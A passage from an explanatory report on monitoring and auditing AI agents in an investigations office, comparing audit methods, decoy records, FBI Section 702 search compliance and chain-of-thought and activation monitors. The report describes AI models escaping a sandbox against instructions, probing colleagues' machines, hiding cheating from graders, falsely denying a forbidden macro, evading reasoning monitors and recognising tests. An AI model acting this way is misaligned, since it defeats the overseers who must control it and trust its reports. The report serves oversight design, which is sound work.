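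The subcontractor is a harder case because nobody in the file has identified it, so the agent's legitimate query about its account would fail the same test. The office could let the agent look up an account owner's name but not the transactions, and an officer could then decide whether to add the owner to the case. The agent must not be able to edit the list of subjects, because it might add the sister and then pass every check.

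This comparison needs a case record that a computer can read. An office that records its suspicions in long memos would first have to turn them into lists of names, dates and approvals. In doing so, it might find that its staff had never agreed on who counts as a subject.

### Decoy records

An agency can also plant decoys, which are invented records that no legitimate task would require anyone to open. In the 1980s Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a Californian laboratory, wrote fake files about a missile defence project. An intruder spent so long reading them that telephone engineers could trace his connection to West Germany.

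The fraud office might create a bank account record for a politician who does not exist. No case would mention him, so an alert when an agent opened the record would rarely be a false alarm. Only opening the record should trigger the alert, because a broad but proper search might list it among its results.

Such decoys are much better at detecting wide trawling than a single improper search. Suppose the office hides 50 of them among a million accounts. An agent that opened 1,000 accounts at random would have about a 5% chance of hitting a decoy, and one that opened 100,000 would have a chance above 99%. The agent that looks up the sister opens one real account, chosen for a reason, and would almost certainly miss all the decoys.

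The office could place decoys where an overstepping agent is likely to go. It might leave an unused password in a colleague's case notes and raise an alert if anyone tried it. This would catch an agent that had been refused access and was looking for another way in. A record of an invented cousin of the director, with his own account, might catch an agent that followed family links, but the false record could also end up in a report to prosecutors. Capable models may also recognise a clumsy decoy, since some already look for signs that they are in a test. A month without alerts is therefore only weak evidence that the agent kept to its cases.

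### Reading a sample or checking every query

Auditors often have time to read only a random sample. Suppose the fraud agent made 10,000 queries in a month and 20 were improper. If an auditor draws 200 at random, each improper query has a 98% chance of being left out. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.98^20, or 67%, so the auditor has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one. To raise that to 95%, she would have to read about 1,400 queries.

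A program can check all 10,000 queries against the case records. Suppose 15 of the 20 improper queries concern people outside the case, and the program flags those 15 along with 2% of the proper queries. The table compares the methods, assuming a person spends ten minutes on each query they read.

| Method | Queries a person reads | Staff hours | Improper queries found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
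| Random sample of 200 | 200 | 33 | 0.4 |
| Random sample of 1,400 | 1,400 | 233 | 2.8 |
| Program checks all, person reads the flagged ones | About 215 | 36 | 15 |
| Person reads all | 10,000 | 1,667 | 20 |

The program finds most of the improper queries and takes about the same staff time as the small sample. It cannot find the other five because they break none of its rules, so the office should still sample the queries that passed. A sample of 200 of those would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the five. If the pattern continued, ten monthly samples would have a better than 60% chance of including at least one such query.

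How the auditor draws the sample also matters, because errors tend to cluster. If all 20 improper queries came from one session of 200, an auditor who read one of the month's 50 sessions at random would have a 2% chance of finding them. If she instead read 200 queries drawn at random from the whole month, she would still have a 33% chance of finding at least one, and she could then read the rest of that session to find the others.

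### The FBI's searches of foreign-intelligence data

American agencies have already tried most of these methods on people. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The collection also picks up Americans' communications with those foreigners. FBI staff can search what the bureau receives, including by an American's name, phone number or email address.

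The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes a three-part standard for each search. The searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid collecting much else. The fraud office would ask something close to this of its agent. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit the searches and must report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The FBI has also had its own audit office since 2020.

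The auditors found few problems at first, but from about 2016 they saw a sharp rise in improper searches. Many came from staff who misunderstood the standard, and others from "batch jobs", in which one person ran a long list of names with a single justification. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. In April 2022 the court described more than 278,000 improper searches, including one batch of over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and searches on people arrested during protests. FBI staff also searched improperly for members of Congress.

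Some of the causes were in the software. Before the FBI required its staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data, some of them searched it without knowing. An agent connected to every database by default could make the same mistake far more often. If an agent misreads a rule, the error can also affect every case it handles.

#### Which reforms worked

The FBI's first fix, starting in 2019, required staff to give a reason before they could see the results of a search about an American, but they could pick one from a menu. The court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and in 2021 the FBI began to require a written explanation. Since 2023, staff have had to write it before they run the search.

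An agent would need a stricter version of this rule, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any search. The fraud office could require the agent to cite a document in the case file, and a program could check that the document exists and names the person. An officer would still have to judge whether the document gives grounds for suspicion.

In April 2024 Congress turned several of the FBI's reforms into law and added new ones. A supervisor or lawyer had to approve nearly every search about an American in advance, and the Justice Department had to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI labelled as being about an American. Staff who repeatedly broke the rules could lose access. The FBI also suspends a person's access to raw data immediately after an incident, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. An agency could suspend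 an AI agent's access in the same way, but it should also suspend every copy with the same model and instructions.

Compliance appears to have improved a great deal. HSToday reported that an FBI audit after the 2021 and 2022 reforms found that 96% of searches complied, up 14 percentage points from before the reforms. DOJ OIG put compliance at 98.6% for the year to April 2025. Auditors judged 127 of about 9,089 searches about Americans improper, and 68 of those failed the three-part standard. Of the 68, 37 failed because of typing errors, 13 because the searcher had left out a limit on the search, such as a type of case, and 18 because the searcher lacked sufficient facts.

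Those 18 are about 20 in every 10,000, the same rate as in the sampling example. Auditors who had read only 200 of the searches would probably have missed all 18. In 2023, when auditors still read only a fraction of the searches, the court warned that serious violations might have gone undetected.

The number of FBI searches about Americans also fell, from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024 (Newsday, 2025). It was 7,413 in 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Several officials told the inspector general that staff might now be avoiding searches they ought to run. Strict rules could have the same effect on an AI agent, so an agency should count the leads the agent failed to follow as well as the rules it broke.

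#### Searches that were never counted

The compliance figures come from a full audit of searches that FBI staff themselves marked as being about an American, so they leave out searches that were mislabelled or never recorded. In reviews of other searches, auditors found 66 with the wrong label, about 0.6% of those they checked. One person working from outdated guidance had made 37 of these errors, and an AI agent with an outdated instruction could make as many in an afternoon.

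A bigger dispute concerns filters. In a March 2026 ruling that the government has not published, the surveillance court reportedly objected to tools that let analysts narrow a set of results to one American's messages without the approval, written reason or record that the law requires. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, relaying reports by Wired and the New York Times, adds that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters and that the Justice Department was appealing. In October 2025 the inspector general had noted that a filtering tool generated searches the FBI did not track.

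Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%. FBI Director Kash Patel later told a hearing that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant". Critics say the filtered searches were never logged as searches, so they escaped both the audits and the annual count (Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). Both claims could be true, because the 98.9% figure covers only searches the FBI identified and auditors reviewed. Without access to the ruling, the public cannot tell how many others there were. Two senators say that the ruling documents "serious abuses" and that the government was legally required to release it by 13 September.

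The fraud office could make the same mistake. Suppose it lets its agent download a month of transfers from the firm's bank to look for patterns, and the agent then runs code that picks out the sister's transfers. The log would show one permitted query and nothing about the sister. To catch this, the office would have to record the code the agent ran and treat a filter on a person's name as a search for that person.

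#### The law's present status

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Collection continues because the court's March order allows it until March 2027. The court approves the rules for searches in the same yearly process, so those rules presumably still apply. But the duty to audit every search about an American expired separately, no later than 20 April 2026. Patel says the FBI has introduced a "continuous double audit", but the bureau can drop a voluntary audit more easily than one the law requires.

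The House voted to renew Section 702 until April 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the renewal. In the second half of November, supporters were trying to attach a renewal to a larger bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. More than two dozen advocacy groups oppose that plan. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that the groups argue in a letter that AI makes it cheaper and easier for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data.

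The FBI's auditors have also had trouble keeping up. The bureau's internal audit office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of another division. Some other FBI work gets much less checking, including "assessments", which are inquiries that the FBI can open without specific evidence of wrongdoing. GAO (2026), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules for assessments. The FBI acknowledges that this probably produces an undercount. Justice Department auditors review a sample of the national security assessments at each field office about every four years. If the FBI gave this work to AI agents, it would have no reliable human error rate to compare theirs with.

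### What a complete log can miss

A query can match every field in the case record and still be improper because of its purpose. Suppose the investigator wants to read her tenant's bank records. She adds the tenant to the building firm's case as a possible subcontractor, cites an invoice with a similar surname, and asks the agent to check his account. The agent's query now has a case, a named subject and a supporting document, so the checking program allows it. An auditor who read the entry would probably approve it too.

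The office might catch her by looking for subjects whom an investigator added shortly before a single search and never mentioned again. It could also compare subjects' names with what it knows about its staff, such as their addresses and landlords. These checks would also flag many honest leads that went nowhere. Someone would have to ask her about the tenant, and the answer might depend on facts that aren't in the office's computers.

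Omissions from a summary are even harder to detect. If the fraud agent leaves out three suspicious payments, the log shows only proper queries and a finished report. A program could list every payment the agent read but did not mention, but most of those would be ordinary purchases of cement and timber. The office could give a sample of cases to a second investigator, who would work from the stored records without seeing the agent's summary. If she found the three payments, the office would know the summary was wrong. The record of tool calls would not show whether the agent had overlooked them or left them out on purpose. To learn that, the office would need evidence of how the agent reached its conclusions.

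## Monitoring an agent's behaviour and reasoning while it works

The fraud office could look for that evidence in the agent's actions and reasoning during the job. A monitor is a person or program that checks an agent's actions or reasoning while it works or soon afterwards. For an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls per task, the monitor is usually another AI model, which passes anything suspicious to a person. The monitor can examine the agent's actions in sequence, the reasoning the agent writes out, or the activity inside the model that produces both. The office needs more help from the supplier to monitor written reasoning than to monitor actions, and it needs the most help to monitor the model's internal activity.

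### Actions in sequence

The program that compares queries with the case record judges them one at a time. Suppose it refuses the query about the director's sister, and the agent then searches the case notes for her surname, opens a shared spreadsheet of addresses, and runs code over a month of bank transfers it had already downloaded. Each step might pass on its own, but together they are an attempt to get the information the agent was just refused. A monitor that reads the whole session could recognise this. It could also catch the missing payments if the agent's code listed them as unmatched but its summary left them out.

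OpenAI added a monitor of this kind after problems with a model it had trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experiment in which staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The task's public instructions told entrants to post on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up. In another case, it bypassed a control by combining steps that each looked acceptable.

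OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the session so far for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that everything they missed was low severity, but it gives no rates and judged the severity itself.

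An investigations office might judge some of those misses more harshly. In one, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, began logging in to other machines in its owner's area, and tried but failed to get into machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had no good reason to do this. The equivalent in the fraud office would be an agent that found a file missing and started trying to open its colleagues' case files.

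This kind of monitoring requires the least cooperation from a supplier. Tool calls pass through the software around the model, so an office that runs that software already has them. If the office rents a finished agent that runs on the supplier's computers, the contract should require the supplier to report each action to the office as it happens.

### The written reasoning

The agent's chain of thought might explain the missing payments. The agent may have written that the three payments were probably a bookkeeping delay, which would be a mistake of judgement. It would be much more worrying if the agent had written that the investigator wanted the case closed and would prefer a clean summary.

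Models sometimes openly describe their misbehaviour in their reasoning. For its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI searched the reasoning from past training and test runs, using millions of runs to study how serious the misbehaviour was. It found that models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the programs that graded them, and that their reasoning was "highly explicit" about these attempts. But the absence of such statements is weak evidence of good conduct. In AISI's follow-up on Mythos 5, many runs ended in an attack without any explicit reasoning about harm.

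Written reasoning has also become less useful for monitoring in OpenAI's newest major model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can use its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitor when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from such tests, but it takes the trend seriously.

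Future designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly worried other developers would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

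An agency can't wait for that standard, but it can make requests through its contracts. Commercial services often return only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may leave out the one sentence that matters, so the office should ask for the full text. It should also ask the supplier to report, before replacing a model, whether the new model's reasoning is harder to read. Otherwise an update that improves the agent's work could weaken the monitor without the agency noticing.

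### Activity inside the model

A model works internally with long lists of numbers, called activations, and only part of what they represent reaches its written text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates activations into sentences. It uses three copies of a model:

1. The first copy is the model under study, which does its task as usual.
2. The second copy receives some of its activations and writes an explanation of them in ordinary language.
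3. The third copy sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the original numbers.

Training rewards explanations from which the activations can be rebuilt accurately, because an accurate rebuild should require an informative explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) measures success as the share of variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions capture. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect match. The paper's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the explanations lose a fair amount of what the activations contain.

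#### Where the explanation and the answer differed

In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that figure, and a separate method of tracing the model's computation supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

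Similarly, an agent in the fraud office might query the firm's payments, receive one total, and report a different one that it had estimated from the invoices. An auditor would find the mismatch by comparing the report with the stored result, but might need the internal evidence to explain it.

In a more troubling example, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are short stored routines, in a training task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. Its written output never gave a reason for the line, but the explanations suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead whatever would grade the work.

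The method can also detect when an agent suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never expressed it. The figure was 26% of problems on a well-known coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations whose users had allowed Anthropic to train on them. The fraud office could use such readings to judge its own trials. If the agent handled the invented case perfectly but its activations suggested that it had recognised a test, the office should give the result less weight.

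Anthropic also repeated a version of its 2025 exercise in finding an objective that researchers had trained into a model. This time an AI program investigated, without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the explanations and less than 3% without them. Even with the explanations, it failed at least 85% of the time, on a model that the researchers knew to be misaligned.

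#### Errors and expense

The explanations can be false. One included the claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, which further training did not reduce. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm a finding by other means before relying on it.

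Reading an agent's activations for themes could mislead a fraud office. The agent works on documents about deception, so its activations would presumably contain themes such as concealment and false invoices even when it behaved perfectly. The researchers had a mild version of this problem. Their check for whether a model suspected it was being tested flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

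The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens to explain the activations at a single token. At 300 tokens per explanation, explaining every token in a 20,000-token session would produce six million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts. To look for signs that the model suspected a test, the researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript, which would take about 15,000 tokens at the same rate. The fraud office could reserve the method for sessions that another check had already flagged, such as the one with the missing payments.

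To do this, the office would need the full text of the session. It would also need either access to the same version of the model, including its weights, or a supplier willing to run the tool inside the office's network. Anthropic has released the tool's code and trained versions of the tool for several open models, so an agency that runs one of those models could start on its own. Such a model might be worse at resisting planted instructions than a leading commercial one. An agency that uses Claude would depend on Anthropic.

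### What developers report about monitors in use

OpenAI has described its monitoring in some detail, but its results are self-reported. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, it had focused its reasoning monitors more on staff who used its models for coding than on research runs like the one that went wrong. By its August report, it had extended the monitors to training runs and tests of its leading models, and it now aims to cover every job in which a model has tools.

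OpenAI states in its safety overview that it monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, and that this takes significant computing power. Its instructions for developers describe narrower coverage. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* excludes requests sent through Chat Completions, an older interface that many programs still use. Some requests through the newer interface produce alerts but no automatic stop. An office that built its agent on the older interface could wrongly think it had this monitoring.

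OpenAI also compared its models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's overview doesn't give the number of flags or the share that reviewers confirmed. The comparison is also ambiguous because a model that writes down less of its incriminating reasoning may receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

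Tests that count actions avoid this problem, but their results conflict. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes hacking tests with decoy targets, which Sol tried to reach in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, however, Astra looked much worse than Sol. An agency should not treat a drop in flags as proof that a new model is safer.

OpenAI has also published goals, but few results, for how quickly it alerts staff. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. It claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what that incident looked like, so the claim is much weaker evidence than detecting an incident in live use would be.

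OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May. The June alert did not stop the test, so a better monitor would have made little difference unless someone had also acted on what it found.

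### A thousand false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can raise far more alarms than its reviewers can take seriously. Suppose a large agency's agents make one million tool calls a month, ten of them improper, and the monitor catches 90% of the improper calls but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 168 hours, a month's work for one full-time employee. That employee would read about 110 false alarms for every true one, and might start dismissing them as quickly as doctors dismiss prescription warnings.

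The same monitor would seem excellent in the fraud office. If the office's agent made 10,000 queries a month and 20 were improper, the monitor would raise 18 true alarms and only 10 false ones. The monitor would be no more accurate there, but improper calls would be 200 times as common. An agency therefore can't judge a supplier's accuracy figures without some idea of how often its own agents overstep.

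At this scale, a low false-alarm rate matters more than catching the last few percent of improper calls. Catching all of them would add one detection a month, but if the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of proper calls instead of 0.1%, the agency would need about ten full-time reviewers.

Ranking calls by the harm they could do reduces the work. Suppose the agency puts 5% of calls in a high-risk group, which includes messages to outsiders, changes to records and searches about people outside the case. Suppose also that 8 of the 10 improper calls fall in that group and that the monitor is equally accurate inside and outside it. The last row of the table shows the result if the agency ranks calls badly and only 2 of the 10 fall in the group.

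| Alarms that staff review | Alarms per month | Staff hours | Improper calls found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,009 | 168 | 9 |
| High-risk group only | 57 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| High-risk group and a random tenth of the others | 152 | 25 | 7.4 |
| High-risk group only, after poor ranking | 52 | 8.6 | 1.8 |

A good ranking saves more than 90% of the review time and loses about two of the nine catches. A poor one takes almost the same time as the good one but loses seven. An agency could easily end up with a poor ranking by treating only emails and deletions as risky, which would leave the search of the sister's account in the low-risk group. Reviewing a random tenth of the low-risk alarms would find an improper call only about twice a year, but it is still worth doing because reviewers would otherwise never see any of them and could not learn that the ranking was wrong.

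If the monitor paused a task at each false alarm, the agency would also have more than 30 needless stops a day. OpenAI warned customers that its checks may sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. The agency could reserve automatic pauses for the high-risk group and let other flagged tasks continue while they await review.

OpenAI's service monitors the agent while it continues to work, so the agent may complete an action before the monitor flags it. OpenAI still recommends human approval for consequential actions.

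### Secret logs and cleared reviewers

On a classified network, the supplier may be unable to do any of this monitoring. Anthropic, for example, cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov. The agency would have to run the monitor on its own computers and investigate the alarms itself.

The closest commercial parallel is a system for customers who do not let OpenAI keep their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff would learn the category and severity of an alert, and the customer would investigate with its own records. The company was testing the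 system with early customers in August. An intelligence agency might refuse to share even an alert's category and severity, because it could be secret that an agent on a particular system had tried to move data.

An agency would also need more detail than these alerts provide. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four categories: potentially unintended data transfers, data access, destructive activity and everything else. "Data access" would fit the query about the sister, but it would also fit much of an investigator's ordinary work. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, customers with zero data retention get no detailed explanation when the monitor ends a task, and they can't resume it. An agency with zero data retention would therefore need its own record of the session to find out why its agent was stopped.

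The people who review alarms need access to the secrets involved. Agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, and a clearance alone doesn't give someone access to all of them. The thousand alarms therefore can't go into one queue. An agency with ten compartments might need a reviewer and a substitute for each, even if some compartments produced only five alarms a month. Matching OpenAI's round-the-clock response would take even more people, because staffing one post day and night takes at least four or five.

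The monitor creates its own access problem, because it has to read the case file, the query and often the result to judge whether a query fits a case. If one monitor checked every agent, it would have wider access than any of them, and probably wider than almost any official. That would make it the program in the building that an intelligence service would most want to compromise. Least privilege should therefore apply to the monitor too. It could have read-only access and no way to contact outsiders, with a separate copy for each compartment.

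Separate copies of the monitor would miss patterns that cross compartments, such as the same model making the same unauthorised search in five compartments. The agency could let the copies share alert categories and counts without the underlying content, much as OpenAI plans to do with its customers.

### Who may stop the agent

OpenAI's internal rules are a useful starting point. Staff who receive a page may end the experiment, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responded. These measures reverse the usual burden of proof by stopping work unless someone can show that it is safe, whereas the test had continued after the June alert.

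The rule for users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex is less suitable for an agency. When the monitor pauses a task in those products, the user may be able to review the findings and let the agent continue. This works when an agent has misunderstood a programmer's request, but the investigator who asked for her tenant's bank records would be reviewing an alarm about her own misconduct. An agency should let any officer on duty stop an agent, but only someone outside the case should be able to restart it after a serious alarm.

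If the agency uses a model through the supplier's service, the supplier may be able to stop the agent too. When OpenAI's monitor ends a conversation in the developer interface, OpenAI does not let anyone resume it. The Pentagon refused to give suppliers a veto over its operations, and an automatic stop during an operation could have much the same effect as a veto. An agency that can't accept that risk should run its own monitor and settle in the contract whether the supplier keeps any power to interrupt the agent.

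Stopping an agent suddenly can also do damage if it is halfway through repairing a network. For such work, the agency could set the monitor to block new changes but let the agent finish or reverse the one under way. The agent could still read and report, and the duty officer would decide what to do next.
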